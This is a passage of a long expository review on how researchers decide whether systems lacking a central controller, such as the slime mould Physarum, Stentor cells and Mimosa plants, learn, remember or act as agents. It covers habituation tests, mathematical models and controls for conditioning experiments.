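# Criteria for attributing learning, memory and agency to systems without a central controller

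## Systems without a central controller and what is claimed about them

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a creeping organism found in damp forests, has no brain or neurons, but biologists report that it chooses between foods, keeps track of where it has been and learns to tolerate bitter substances. It is one of the best-studied systems without a central controller, meaning a part that collects information from the other parts and directs what they do. Researchers have made similar claims about other systems that lack one, including other single cells, plants, insect colonies and some machines. Whether such a claim is right depends on the criterion, the condition a system must meet to count as having learning, memory or agency. Researchers use several criteria, and the same organism can meet some but not others.

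### How Physarum coordinates itself

During its feeding stage, *Physarum* is a single cell with millions of nuclei, called a plasmodium. In *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on the species, Reid (2023) puts its maximum size at about 900 square centimetres and its top speed at 5 centimetres an hour. A fan-shaped front searches for food, and the cell's contents flow back and forth through a network of tubes behind it in a cycle of one to five minutes. A fragment cut from the plasmodium reorganises within minutes into a complete, independent one, which would be hard to explain if one region controlled the cell.

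The tube walls contract rhythmically, using the same proteins as human muscle. Food speeds up the contractions nearby and softens the cell there, so material flows towards it. Light and certain salts stiffen the cell and hold the flow back. Each patch of wall also draws its neighbours towards its own rhythm, so a local disturbance spreads as a wave. Tubes along the wave carry more fluid and thicken, while tubes across it wither. Reid adds evidence for an unidentified substance, probably calcium ions or the energy-carrying molecule ATP, that travels with the flow and strengthens contractions. It is still unclear how these processes produce coordination across the whole body. *Slow modulation of the contraction patterns in Physarum polycephalum* (2025) treats the mutual influence of flow, mechanical stress and contraction as no more than a strong candidate.

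Schick, Eichenlaub and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making in light-trapped slime molds involves active mechanical processes*, observed this coordination producing something like a decision. Physarum avoids blue light, so they used it to confine 32 starved plasmodia in traps of five shapes. The plasmodia pushed small protrusions into the light all around the boundary, then broke out along the longest axis of the trap. In a hexagonal trap that the researchers analysed closely, exploration lasted about an hour and a half. The main contraction wave kept changing direction until about 20 minutes before the escape, when it settled in the direction of the escape route. They propose that the shape of the network limits which contraction patterns are possible, and that the pattern that moves material best eventually dominates. The support from their model is weaker than the observation, because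 the model's predicted direction matched the hexagon escape only after they added a hole that was present in the real network.

*Emergence of behaviour in a self-organized living matter network* (Fleig, Kramar and colleagues, 2022) describes a related shift in a plasmodium given food on one side. Its growth reversed direction while a few large contraction patterns dominated, and many patterns mixed briefly whenever one of these gave way to another.

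### Three answers about one organism

Physarum is famous for a maze experiment by Nakagaki and colleagues, which Reid describes. They let a plasmodium fill a maze that connected two food sources by four routes. It withdrew from the dead ends and the longer routes until a single tube traced the shortest path. This is impressive, but it differs from a rat running towards a goal because the organism occupied every route at the start. In Adamatzky's maze, the food's chemical trail diffused along the corridors, and Physarum only had to follow it.

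In *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, Hallgren (2026) uses the literature of several disciplines to reconstruct how each would answer whether something that does this is an agent. The figures described below are therefore types, not survey respondents.

A control theorist would say yes, in a thin sense, and describe the organism as a set of linked feedback loops. Let $\rho_i$ be the density of protoplasm (the living contents of the cell) in tube segment $i$, and $\rho_i^*$ the density towards which that segment tends, given the nutrients around it. Then

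$$\frac{d\rho_i}{dt} = \alpha(\rho_i^* - \rho_i) + \beta \sum_{j \in N(i)} (\rho_j - \rho_i)$$

The first term pulls each segment towards its own set point with strength $\alpha$. The second lets material spread between the segment and its neighbours $N(i)$ at rate $\beta$. Agency in this sense means correcting errors, so a thermostat has it too. Hallgren says the model predicts convergence on the best path, but nothing in the equation makes busy tubes thicker, and according to Reid, this thickening selects the shortest route.

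A cognitive scientist would probably say that Physarum does not solve the maze, because it has no working memory and no representation of a goal. "Solving" is then a figure of speech for the effects of chemical gradients and mechanical constraints. A developmental biologist would say that Physarum does solve it, and would mean more by this than a control theorist would. On this view, regions of the cell are competent sub-agents with local goals $g_1, \dots, g_n$, and the goal of the whole is some function of these goals and of the coordination $C$ between the sub-agents: $G = f(g_1, \dots, g_n, C)$. Hallgren leaves $f$ unspecified, so the formula expresses a commitment to this view but cannot by itself be used to make predictions.

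### Four kinds of system

Discussions of Physarum often bring in jellyfish, ants and robots, as if all of these lacked the same thing.

Physarum is aneural, meaning that it has no neurons. So are plants and *Stentor roeseli*, a trumpet-shaped single cell that anchors itself to a surface by a holdfast. The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported over a century ago that a *Stentor* under repeated irritation reacts with increasingly vigorous avoidance, and finally lets go and swims away. Gunawardena (2022), in *Learning Outside the Brain*, stresses that the cell ends up doing something different, whereas simpler forms of learning only weaken or strengthen one response. Jennings took such behaviour as a sign of agency and learning in cells. His contemporary Jacques Loeb held that chains of reactions to outside cues explained all of it, and Loeb's view prevailed, partly because a later attempt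 to reproduce the *Stentor* results failed. Gunawardena argues that this attempt was flawed, and reports that his own decade-long project confirmed the sequence of reactions Jennings described. He has a stake in the dispute, which he acknowledges, and confirming that the sequence occurs does not settle whether it counts as learning.

Jellyfish have neurons. PBS's *No brain for jellyfish no problem* gives the usual picture, in which they rely on nerve nets and have no control centre. Satterlie (2011) disputes this textbook view in *Do jellyfish have central nervous systems?* He argues that a radially symmetrical animal meets the world equally on all sides, so it cannot have a brain at its front end, but its nerve cells may still condense into rings. In *Nervous System Centralization in Jellyfish*, he describes rings that contain several parallel conducting systems and counts them as a form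 of centralisation.

Ant colonies and robot swarms are groups of separate bodies. No ant directs the colony, but every ant has a brain. This complicates any claim that the colony has learned something, because the learning may have occurred in individual ants. Groups of language-model agents (programs in which a large language model chooses actions, uses tools and reacts to the results) pose the same difficulty. Ant colonies and Physarum plasmodia can still behave comparably. Reid and his co-workers tested both in the same maze and then changed it. The ants settled faster on the best route, while Physarum adapted better to the change.

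Some artificial networks also have parts that adjust locally. In some circuits, for example, each element changes its own resistance according to the voltages applied to it. The elements have no brains, unlike ants, and the network does not grow or feed itself, unlike Physarum. Engineers chose the rule for adjusting the elements.

### Central in what respect, and how much

A system can lack a central controller for one process and have one for another. In an ordinary artificial neural network, no unit directs the others while the network produces an answer. During training, however, a separate procedure acts as a central controller by measuring the error of the whole network and working out how every connection should change. Robots in a swarm may each choose their own movements while all running a program that engineers tuned beforehand on a single computer. The term "decentralised" is therefore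 unclear unless the writer specifies whether it refers to how a system acts, learns or is trained.

Decentralization is also a matter of degree. In an experiment that Reid describes, Ray and colleagues stretched a single Physarum tube between two foods and measured its contractions at 50 points. When the foods were identical, information passed from the two ends to the middle. When one food was better, information passed from the region near the rejected food to the region near the chosen one. The measure captures statistical dependence and cannot establish cause, but it suggests that, although Physarum has no brain, some regions influence the others more, and that which regions do so changes with the food available.

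Some of the organisation may lie outside the body. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) regard Physarum in a maze as a hybrid system because the experimenter's walls, although they carry no information about the best route, restrict the organism's spontaneous growth so that efficient networks survive.

### Two definitions of learning

Barron, Hebets and colleagues (2015) collected definitions of learning from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and machine learning in *Embracing multiple definitions of learning*. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, put the number at more than 50. The choice between two of these definitions matters most for systems without a controller.

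Learning can mean a change in behaviour caused by experience. The psychologist Jan De Houwer and his colleagues narrowed this definition in *What is learning?* (2013), where the change must result from regularities in the organism's environment, such as an event that keeps recurring. Researchers can apply their definition without looking inside the system, which makes it attractive for organisms whose inner workings are obscure. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research* reports that De Houwer and Sean Hughes applied a definition of this type to schools of fish, robots and genes.

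Defining learning as a change in behaviour caused by experience is too broad, because experience can also change behaviour without any learning. Barron and colleagues give the example of someone who walks more slowly after spraining an ankle. Researchers usually respond by listing the kinds of change that don't count. *Learning in Plants*, a review of work on the sensitive plant *Mimosa pudica*, excludes development, fatigue, adaptation and daily rhythms. The definition can also be too narrow, because a system may store something without ever showing it in its behaviour, which Lövdén and colleagues call behavioural silence.

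The other definition makes learning the acquisition of information about the world. Gunawardena gives it two conditions. First, the mutual information between the states of the environment, $X$, and the internal states of the system, $Y$, must increase:

$$I(X,Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

This quantity is zero when the states of the system and the environment are statistically independent, and it grows as the system's state becomes a better guide to the environment's. Second, the system must represent the information internally in a way that can influence its later behavior. Without the second condition, anything affected by its surroundings would qualify.

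Vaccination shows how much the definitions differ. A vaccinated body holds information about a pathogen and can use it, so it has learned by Gunawardena's definition, even if the pathogen never appears and no behaviour changes. Bacteria with the CRISPR immune system also qualify, because they copy pieces of an invading virus's genetic material into their own DNA and use the copies to recognise the virus when it returns.

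Applying this definition requires knowing the system's internal states, which is mostly not possible for Physarum or Stentor. The definition is also broad, and Gunawardena accepts that it counts a cell in an embryo as learning when signals from its neighbours switch its fate. Lövdén and colleagues think that information processing alone is too broad a criterion, since maturation and hormones also involve it. They require that the information come from the system's environment and that the system afterwards respond differently to the same information.

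Memory is the storage and later retrieval of information. Reid notes that computers have memory by this definition, just as brains do. Minimal agency is the least a system must have or do to count as an agent, and it does not assume conscious intentions.

### What a criterion can ask for

The criteria for learning, memory and agency fall into three kinds. Behavioural criteria concern what a system does. For example, Reid defines a decision as selecting among alternatives based on features the entity can perceive. Physarum meets this definition because it takes poor food in the dark over rich food under bright light, unless the rich food is at least five times as concentrated.

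Mechanistic criteria concern how a system learns. A 1976 definition collected by Barron and colleagues counts only changes that experience produces by acting on the central nervous system. Physarum, Stentor and plants have no central nervous system, so the definition excludes them before any experiment begins and is useless for finding out whether they learn. But mechanistic criteria need not mention neurons. An example is Gunawardena's requirement that the system have an internal representation.

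Organisational criteria concern how a system maintains itself, and they matter mainly in theories of agency. A living cell builds and repairs the parts it depends on, but a robot swarm that relies on engineers for repairs and fresh batteries does not, so it could pass every behavioural test and still fail these criteria.

Even when a system clearly passes a test, people can disagree about what the result means. "Physarum is an agent" may be meant literally, as a claim whose truth doesn't depend on its usefulness, or it may mean that treating Physarum as an agent predicts its behaviour well. Hallgren takes the second view, building on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. He regards the disciplines as having chosen different compressed models for different purposes.

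The distinction between a useful description and literal agency matters because useful descriptions are easy to find. Solé and colleagues point out that the equations for flow through Physarum's tubes on a fixed graph are those of a network of electrical resistors, in which currents divide in the way that dissipates the least power. Saying that the current "looks for" the easiest path gives correct predictions. If that were enough for literal agency, a few connected resistors would be an agent. Those who see cognition as a distinct kind, present only above some threshold, worry that such a standard would make the concept trivial, while others answer that cognition comes in degrees, with no lower threshold.

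Hallgren goes further and concludes from the success of several models that agency is not an inherent property waiting to be discovered. That doesn't follow, because several models can each be useful while there is still a fact about whether the organism carries a trace of its past. His own cognitive scientist depends on such facts, since refusing to call Physarum an agent comes with the predictions that it will not learn from experience and will respond only to present conditions. Reid reviews experiments with repeated exposure to bitter substances and with regularly timed cold air that appear to contradict both predictions. Whether they do depends on how well the experimenters excluded simpler explanations.

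## Habituation: testing whether a system learns to ignore a stimulus

Physarum's growing tolerance of bitter substances may be habituation, in which an organism responds less to a repeated stimulus for reasons other than fatigue or sensory adaptation. People habituate when they stop noticing the hum of a washing machine. Biologists generally regard habituation as the simplest form of learning. It is also one of the easiest to look for in an organism without neurons, because the experimenter only has to repeat a stimulus and measure a response.

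Ignoring a harmless stimulus is useful when responding would interfere with an organism's other activities. The sensitive plant *Mimosa pudica* folds its leaves when shaken, which can cut its photosynthesis by up to 40%. *Stentor* contracts into a ball and cannot feed until it stretches out again. *Habituation as optimal filtering* (Gershman, 2024) treats habituation as a problem of judging danger from unreliable signals. In Gershman's model, the strength of the response equals the probability that a disturbance exceeds some danger threshold. Each mild stimulus lowers that probability, so the response weakens. The model explains why habituation would be useful, but an organism could get the same benefit without calculating any probabilities.

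### The hallmarks

Wilhelm Pfeffer described what we would now call habituation in Mimosa in 1873, but researchers did not agree on a definition for almost a century. According to Gagliano, Abramson and Depczynski (2017), in *Plants learn and remember*, agreement came when Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer listed nine behavioural characteristics in 1966. Rankin and colleagues revised the list in 2009. Their definition, which the review *Habituation to pain* quotes, explicitly excludes declines caused by sensory adaptation or fatigue. The revised list has ten hallmarks:

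| Hallmark | What the experimenter observes |
|---|---|
| Response decrement | The response to a repeated stimulus weakens until it levels off |
| Spontaneous recovery | The response returns, at least partly, when the stimulus stops |
| Potentiation | After recovery, a further series of stimuli produces a faster or deeper decline |
| Frequency sensitivity | Closely spaced stimuli produce a faster or deeper decline, and faster recovery |
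| Intensity sensitivity | Weak stimuli produce a faster or deeper decline, and very strong ones may produce none |
| Stimulus specificity | The organism still responds to a different stimulus |
| Dishabituation | After a different, usually strong stimulus, the response to the original one returns |
| Habituation of dishabituation | The different stimulus restores less of the response each time |
| Subliminal accumulation | Stimuli given after the response has levelled off still have effects, such as delaying recovery |
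| Long-term habituation | Some of the effects last for hours, days or weeks |

Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026), in *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*, treat only the decrement and spontaneous recovery as necessary. The other eight items on the list describe further structure that only some habituating systems have, and Smart and colleagues warn against using the list as a checklist. Its wording is also loose in places. For example, "faster or deeper" covers two different changes, and this ambiguity matters a good deal for potentiation.

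### Excluding fatigue and sensory adaptation

A response can weaken even if the system has learned nothing. *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)* defines the two usual alternative explanations as motor fatigue, in which repeated stimulation has exhausted the muscles, and sensory adaptation, in which the organs that detect the stimulus have become less sensitive. For a plant or a single cell, "muscles" has to mean whatever produces the movement, and "organs" may mean molecules in a membrane.

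Spontaneous recovery rules out permanent injury. It does little against fatigue, since a tired muscle also recovers with rest.

Stimulus specificity is a better test of fatigue. The experimenter presents a different stimulus that normally produces the same response. If the organism responds as strongly as an untrained organism does, its moving parts are not exhausted. This result does not rule out a loss of sensitivity in the receptors for the original stimulus, because the new stimulus may act on different receptors.

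To test for dishabituation, the experimenter presents a different stimulus and then the original again. If the response to the original returns, the organism probably hadn't lost the ability to detect it or become too tired to move. But a strong stimulus can also make an organism more responsive in general (sensitisation), so the returning response doesn't prove that the second stimulus has undone the habituation. Exhaustion remains a poor explanation in either case. A strong response to the second stimulus itself shows only that the habituation is specific to the original stimulus.

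*Stentor coeruleus*, a relative of the species that Jennings studied, does well on these tests. Rajan and Marshall (2024), in *Cellular cognition*, report that cells that have stopped contracting after gentle taps still contract in response to a hard tap or to light. Repeated hard taps do not habituate them. If contracting tired the cells out, hard taps should tire them at least as quickly as gentle ones. Wood, whose experiments from around 1970 underlie much of this work, also found that the decline in contractions depended on how many taps a cell had received rather than how often it had contracted.

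### Physarum on bitter bridges

*Habituation in non-neural organisms* (Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour, 2016) reports the experiment behind the claim that Physarum habituates. Each plasmodium had to cross a small bridge of agar gel to reach food, once a day for five days. The bridge contained quinine for 140 plasmodia and caffeine for 70, and it was plain for 200 controls. Both substances are bitter and repel Physarum, but the researchers kept the concentrations low enough that the plasmodia would still cross.

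On the first day, the controls took about an hour to enter the bridge and about another hour to cross it. Plasmodia facing quinine took two and a half hours to enter and four hours to cross, stretching out a thin arm instead of spreading. Those facing caffeine took almost five hours to enter but then crossed as quickly as the controls. Over the next four days, both groups entered sooner and spread more widely, and the quinine group eventually crossed about twice as fast.

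In the main test, on the sixth day, trained plasmodia that met their usual substance again spread about as widely as controls on plain agar, but the quinine group was still slower to cross and the caffeine group still slower to enter. Controls meeting either substance for the first time avoided it strongly. The researchers also gave caffeine to some quinine-trained plasmodia and quinine to some caffeine-trained ones, and these behaved like untrained plasmodia.

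All the plasmodia then crossed plain bridges for two days. On the ninth day, the quinine group reacted to quinine as it had on the first day. The caffeine group recovered only partly, and still entered a caffeine bridge sooner than untrained plasmodia. The evidence for recovery is therefore clearer for quinine, though two days may have been too short for the caffeine group to recover fully.

The swap is good evidence against fatigue, because a plasmodium too exhausted to avoid quinine should have failed to avoid caffeine as well. It also rules out a general loss of chemical sensitivity. Boisseau and colleagues say it rules out sensory adaptation too, but the loss could be confined to the receptors for one substance. One of the mechanisms they suggest is that the cell makes fewer quinine or caffeine receptors after each exposure, and they take the lack of transfer between the substances as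 a sign that the change occurs in the primary sensors. In an animal, a change in the sense organ, rather than further along in the nervous system, would normally count as sensory adaptation. A cell has no nervous system, so it is unclear where sensory adaptation should end and habituation begin.

Another problem is that the bitter substance was always followed by food at the end of the bridge, whereas habituation is supposed to involve a stimulus without consequences. Some of the change could therefore have come from learning that quinine leads to food. The experiment had no group that was exposed to the substances without being fed afterwards.

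### The dispute over Mimosa

Gagliano, Renton and colleagues (2014), in *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower*, dropped potted Mimosa plants 15 centimetres onto foam. The fall makes the leaves fold but does no harm. They gave 56 plants, half grown in low light and half in high light, seven series of 60 drops in one day. Some leaves began to reopen after four to six drops of the first series. By the end of training, the leaves had stopped closing altogether. Plants in low light habituated faster, as the researchers had predicted, because folded leaves catch less light and these plants have less to spare.

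After the sixth train of drops, the researchers shook each plant for five seconds. The leaves closed, so the plants could still fold them. Ten minutes later the researchers gave the plants another train of drops, and at its end the leaves were as open as before the shake.

This was a test of stimulus specificity, because the closing that Gagliano and colleagues measured was a response to the shake. They called it a dishabituation test, but dishabituation would have required the leaves to close again in response to the drop, which the measurements did not show.

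Biegler objected in *Insufficient evidence for habituation in Mimosa pudica* (2017). According to the reply by Gagliano and colleagues, he was concerned that they had not tested several hallmarks of habituation and that the plants might have been exhausted. They answered that earlier experiments on Mimosa had covered some of the missing hallmarks, that exhausted plants could not have folded their leaves after the shake, and that he had offered no data of his own. They also say he conceded that fatigue does not easily explain all the results. But they describe the most important observation inconsistently. They first say that the habituated response to the drop reappeared after the shake, which agrees with the 2014 results, but then say that the plants "responded again" to the drop, which contradicts those results.

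The plants' response to the shake is still reasonable evidence against complete exhaustion, but it is weaker evidence against partial exhaustion, because a tired mechanism might respond to a shake and not to a drop. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing a shake that made untrained plants fold their leaves about as effectively as one drop. The effect of light doesn't distinguish habituation from exhaustion, since plants short of energy might also tire sooner.

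How they measured the response is a bigger weakness. They recorded how far the leaves were open at the end of each train, which lasted five or ten minutes depending on the spacing of the drops. A leaf that closed at the first drop and reopened during the train could score the same as one that never closed. The untrained controls received a single drop, so their leaves had no chance to reopen. Recording the response to the first drop of every train would have avoided this problem.

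The same weakness affects the most famous result, that Mimosa remembers. When Gagliano and colleagues retested plants after six undisturbed days, the low-light plants scored the same as at the end of training, while the habituated response of the high-light plants had declined by 23%. The researchers accept that they cannot exclude rapid relearning during the retest, although they saw some plants fail to close fully and others reopen after two or three drops. In another experiment, they moved trained plants from low to high light and found the response unchanged after 28 days.

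Fatigue can hardly last a month. But if the response had not recovered after 28 days, these plants had not yet shown spontaneous recovery, which is one of the two necessary hallmarks. Either a long memory or a lasting physical change caused by the 420 drops could explain this result. Biegler's conclusion that the evidence was insufficient therefore seems fair for the 2014 experiment, even if exhaustion is not the best alternative explanation. *Memory and habituation to harmful and non-harmful stimuli in a field population* (2021), however, treats habituation to harmless stimuli as already demonstrated. It tests whether wild Mimosa also habituates to simulated attacks by herbivores, which the plant should not do if leaf folding is a defence.

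### How little machinery passes the basic test

The two necessary hallmarks require very little. Suppose that a system stores one number, $x$, which starts at zero. Each stimulus and each silent step changes it as follows:

$$x \rightarrow 0.8x + 0.2 \ \text{ after a stimulus}, \qquad x \rightarrow 0.8x \ \text{ after a silent step}$$

The response to a stimulus is $1 - x$, using the value of $x$ just before it changes. The first four responses are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51. After the fourth stimulus, $x$ is about 0.59. Five silent steps reduce it to about 0.19, so the next response is about 0.81. The system has habituated, since its response shows both a clear decrement and spontaneous recovery.

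This kind of memory is called a leaky integrator because it adds up stimuli while some of the total leaks away. It also partly reproduces frequency sensitivity. If a silent step follows every stimulus, the first four responses are 1, 0.84, 0.74 and 0.67, and they level off at about 0.56 instead of falling towards zero.

Smart and colleagues write the same idea in continuous time. With stimulus $u$ and response $y$, their minimal model is

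$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \beta u - \alpha x, \qquad y = \frac{u}{1 + x^N}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how strongly the stimulus builds up the memory, $\alpha$ how fast the memory decays, and $N$ how sharply the memory suppresses the response. The memory is linear, but the response is not, because the model divides the stimulus by a quantity that grows with the memory. Some nonlinearity of this kind is unavoidable. In a linear system whose rules stay the same over time, the response to two successive series of stimuli is the sum of the responses to each series alone, so the first series can weaken the response to the second only if the system can produce negative responses that cancel positive ones.

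An electronic circuit with a capacitor and a diode meets the requirements of decrement and recovery, and so do some materials. These systems learn if learning is defined only as a change in behaviour caused by repeated experience. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd has to add a further criterion, and potentiation is an obvious candidate.

### Weak and strong potentiation

Potentiation seems to show that something remains after the organism has apparently returned to normal. Gershman calls it evidence of an "inactive memory", stored information that behaviour does not immediately reveal. The difficulty is that incomplete recovery can look very similar. If the one-number system receives a second series after its five silent steps, the responses are as follows:

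| Stimulus | First series | Second series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

In both series, each response is exactly 80% of the one before, so the system learns at the same rate. It appears to learn faster in the second series only because its response starts lower and therefore falls below 0.6 at the third stimulus instead of the fourth. Smart and colleagues nevertheless count potentiation among the hallmarks their one-variable model shows, because their mathematical criterion requires only that some responses in a later series be lower than the corresponding ones in the first.

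Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, divide potentiation into a weak and a strong form. In weak potentiation, responses in the second series start at about the same level as in the first, but later responses are lower. In strong potentiation, the organism learns at a different rate in the second series even when its response is at the same level as in the first. To detect strong potentiation, they plot how fast the response is falling against its level and compare the curves for the two series. The curves must differ, because incomplete recovery alone would make the second series start partway along the same curve.

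A single memory variable $x$ normally cannot produce strong potentiation. If each value of $x$ gives a different response, the same response always means the same $x$. Since $x$ determines how much the next stimulus will change $x$, the same response is always followed by the same drop. In the example, the drop is always 20% of the current response, however many series the system has been through.

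A second variable, $z$, removes this restriction. Suppose $z$ builds up during habituation, fades much more slowly than $x$, and changes the rule for updating $x$ after each stimulus to $0.7x + 0.3$. After a long rest, $x$ is back near zero, so the response starts at 1 again. But it then falls faster, to 0.7 and 0.49, because $z$ has not fully faded. Uncertainty plays a similar role in Gershman's model. After a rest, the model's estimate of the danger has returned to normal, but its uncertainty is still lower than at the start, so new stimuli change the response faster.

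Ramdas and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails if different values of $x$ give the same response. Suppose the one-number system responds fully when $x$ is below 0.5 and not at all when it is above. It responds to the first four stimuli and ignores the fifth. After four steps without a stimulus, it responds fully again, but this time it ignores the third stimulus. The system appears to recover completely and then relearns faster, even though it has only one variable.

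### Testing Stentor on a larger scale

Ramdas and colleagues looked for strong potentiation in *Stentor coeruleus*. They put 20 to 30 cells at a time in a dish and tapped it from below with a plunger. Each dish received two series of 60 taps with the same spacing (one, two or three minutes), separated by a rest of one, two, three or five hours. They followed 100 cells in each of the 12 combinations of spacing and rest and recorded whether each cell contracted at each tap, which produced 144,000 responses. Earlier experiments had used a few dozen cells, too few for reliable estimates when each cell's behaviour is partly random.

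When tapped once a minute, a typical cell needed about 11 taps to halve its probability of contracting. The average response declined gradually, but individual cells changed quite abruptly and at different times, most of them between the third and the twenty-seventh tap. After an hour's rest, the probability of contracting had recovered to about 70% of its original value. In the second series, the cells needed 36% fewer taps to halve their response from this lower starting point, whereas the one-number system would have needed the same number as in the first series.

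The curves relating learning rate to response differed between the two series in all 12 conditions, as strong potentiation predicts. Cells that recovered more were also no more or less likely to show potentiation, which would be surprising if one fading variable controlled both. The researchers' evidence that a slow memory charges up during the first series is less convincing. Cells that habituated slowly in the first series did tend to speed up most in the second, but the researchers measured speeding up by dividing the second count of taps by the first. Random variation between the two series would produce the same pattern, because cells with an unusually high first count would tend to have a lower second one.

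eLife published the paper as a preprint with two reviews. One reviewer had long suspected that potentiation in Stentor was just incomplete recovery, and at first thought the new data showed exactly this. The comparison of learning rates changed the reviewer's mind. But the same reviewer noticed that one condition, with taps two minutes apart and an hour's rest, gave an oddly shaped curve. In reply, the researchers traced the oddity to the mathematical function they had fitted to the second series. The other reviewer found it hard to follow the analysis of potentiation to its conclusions. The researchers have promised to explain it better and to make weaker claims about how potentiation fades.

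The odd condition shows how much depends on the fitting. A cell either contracts or doesn't, so its learning rate can't be observed directly. The researchers estimate it from the slope of a smooth curve fitted to a noisy sequence of contractions, and the choice of curve affects the result. The abrupt changes in individual cells also call for caution, because one variable with a sharp threshold can produce the same behavior as two. But the cells changed more gradually when the taps were further apart, and the learning rates differed there as well. The evidence for a second memory is good, though the researchers suggest a more direct test. They would interrupt a series of taps, bring the response back to its starting level by some other means and then resume. If the slow memory exists, the cells should still habituate faster than at first.

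Recovery is separate evidence for more than one variable. After an hour's rest, cells had regained about 70% of their original response if they had been tapped every minute, 47% if every two minutes and 33% if every three. Their responses had started at similar levels and fallen to similar levels by the end of the first series, so with one leaky variable they should have recovered at similar speeds. However, the comparison does not isolate frequency, because 60 taps take three times as long at three-minute intervals as at one-minute intervals.

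### Two ways of modelling habituation

Two groups published mathematical models of habituation in 2024. Smart and colleagues, in *Minimal motifs for habituating systems*, started from the hallmarks of habituation and looked for the simplest equations that would produce them. Eckert and colleagues, in *Biochemically plausible models of habituation for single-cell learning*, used a computer to search networks of reactions like those found in cells for versions that habituate.

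Smart and colleagues start with one leaky variable and add a part for each missing hallmark. A second unit, connected after the first and leaking more slowly, makes recovery faster after frequent stimulation, because frequent stimuli keep the first unit's output low and less reaches the slow memory. Intensity sensitivity needs a stage that compresses strong stimuli before they reach the memory. Separate channels for different stimuli provide specificity, and a rule that makes a second stimulus drain the memory provides dishabituation. A system that shows one hallmark therefore need not have the machinery for another.

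Eckert and colleagues joined two common arrangements in cell signalling. In negative feedback, a product of the response suppresses it. In an incoherent feedforward loop, the stimulus triggers the response and, by another route, something that blocks it. The joined networks contain a fast memory and a slow one. Rajan and Marshall report that these networks show frequency and intensity sensitivity, potentiation, subliminal accumulation and long-term habituation, but lack stimulus specificity and the two hallmarks that involve dishabituation. The missing hallmarks matter because experimenters use stimulus specificity and dishabituation to rule out fatigue and sensory adaptation.

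The models by Eckert and colleagues are closer to chemistry because their parts could correspond to proteins that switch each other on and off, although nobody has identified the proteins. The models by Smart and colleagues make it easier to see what each part does. The difference may be partly superficial, since Smart and colleagues argue that some variables in the biochemical networks merely follow others, and that removing them would leave equations close to their own. Neither group's one-series or two-series simulations settle whether Stentor has strong potentiation. To settle this, a model has to show that learning speeds up at the same level of response, and Ramdas and colleagues criticize both groups for not separating this from incomplete recovery.

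The computer models by Eckert and colleagues show that ordinary cell chemistry would be enough for habituation, but only experiments can show that a particular cell habituates this way. Pesheva's *How Cells Habituate*, an article from Harvard Medical School, presents the work as compelling evidence that single cells could habituate, though it also explains that the researchers used models instead of living cells. When Rajan and Marshall reviewed the work, they pointed out that no one had yet demonstrated frequency-sensitive recovery in a single cell. The 2026 Stentor data now suggest that it occurs.

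Fitting a model to behaviour doesn't reveal the mechanism that produces it. Smart and colleagues describe a study in which Boon and co-workers fitted an extended version of the one-variable model to fruit flies, using 1,050 responses to sudden darkness from each fly. Three parameters per fly captured much of the behaviour, and the differences between flies remained stable for weeks. But a fly has a brain, and the fit doesn't show that the brain contains only a single leaky variable. Likewise, strong potentiation in Stentor shows only that the cell carries at least two traces of its past. Two variables require very little machinery, and an engineer could build them into a circuit.

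## Conditioning and anticipation: testing whether a system learns a relation between events

A system can habituate by storing one number that rises with each stimulus and fades afterwards. Conditioning requires more, because the system must change its response to one event after that event has predicted another. Physarum may have learned such a relation when it crossed bridges containing quinine, since food always followed the quinine.

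### The procedure and its controls

The standard example of conditioning is Ivan Pavlov's work with dogs. Food makes a dog salivate without training, but a ticking metronome does not. Pavlov started the metronome shortly before feeding, and after enough repetitions the dogs salivated at the sound alone. Psychologists call the food the unconditioned stimulus and the sound the conditioned stimulus, but "outcome" and "signal" are simpler names.

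To test another organism in the same way, an experimenter first checks that the outcome reliably produces a response and that the signal does not. The experimenter then presents the signal followed by the outcome many times, and finally presents the signal alone. If the organism now responds to the signal, it may have learned that the signal predicts the outcome.

Sensitisation could produce the same response. Someone who has just heard an explosion may jump at the creak of a door, even though no door creaked before the explosion. Likewise, an organism that has received a series of shocks may react to a faint vibration that it used to ignore. A comparison with untrained organisms would make this look like conditioning, because the untrained ones have had no shocks. Experimenters therefore need other control groups, which receive some of the same treatment without the relation between the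 events:

| Control | What the experimenter does | What it helps to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Signal alone | Repeats the signal without the outcome | A response that grows because the signal is repeated |
| Outcome alone | Repeats the outcome, then tests the signal | Sensitisation by the outcome |
| Unpaired | Presents both equally often but well apart | Sensitisation, and any other effect of receiving both |
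| Random | Presents both at times that have nothing to do with each other | The same, without making the signal a sign of safety |
| Reversed order | Presents the outcome just before the signal | Effects of the two events being close together in time |
| Blind scoring | Has the responses judged by someone who does not know the treatment | The observer's expectations |

The unpaired control is especially useful because both groups receive exactly the same stimuli and only the timing differs. It has a weakness, though. The unpaired organisms could learn that the signal means a period without shocks and respond to it less, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups. The psychologist Robert Rescorla proposed the random control to avoid this. On his account, conditioning depends on how much the signal changes the probability of the outcome:

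$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{signal}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no signal})$$

Suppose a shock follows eight out of ten vibrations, but is just as likely in a period of the same length without a vibration. Then $\Delta P$ is zero, and the vibration is useless as a warning despite the many pairings. Gershman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* that no conditioning occurs under these conditions, a fact biologists did not know in the 1950s.

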